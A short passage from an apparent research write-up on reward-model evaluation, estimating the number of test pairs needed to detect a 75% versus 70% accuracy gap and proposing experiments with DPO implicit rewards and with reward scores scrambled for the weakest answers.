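Such a test would have to be fairly large. If accuracy is 75% on the top pairs and 70% on the bottom ones, the test needs about 640 independent pairs of each kind for the difference to be twice its standard error. RewardBench 2 has only 160 items on precise instructions.

Researchers could also use the same graded answers to test a DPO-trained model, ranking them once by its implicit rewards and once by its probabilities. To find out whether the order of the weakest answers matters for later training, they could take a reward model that stands in for the true reward, scramble its scores for only those answers, and train one language model on the scrambled scores and another on the originals. Both sets of scores would rank the other answers identically at the start, so a difference in true reward between the two trained models would come from the order of the weakest answers.
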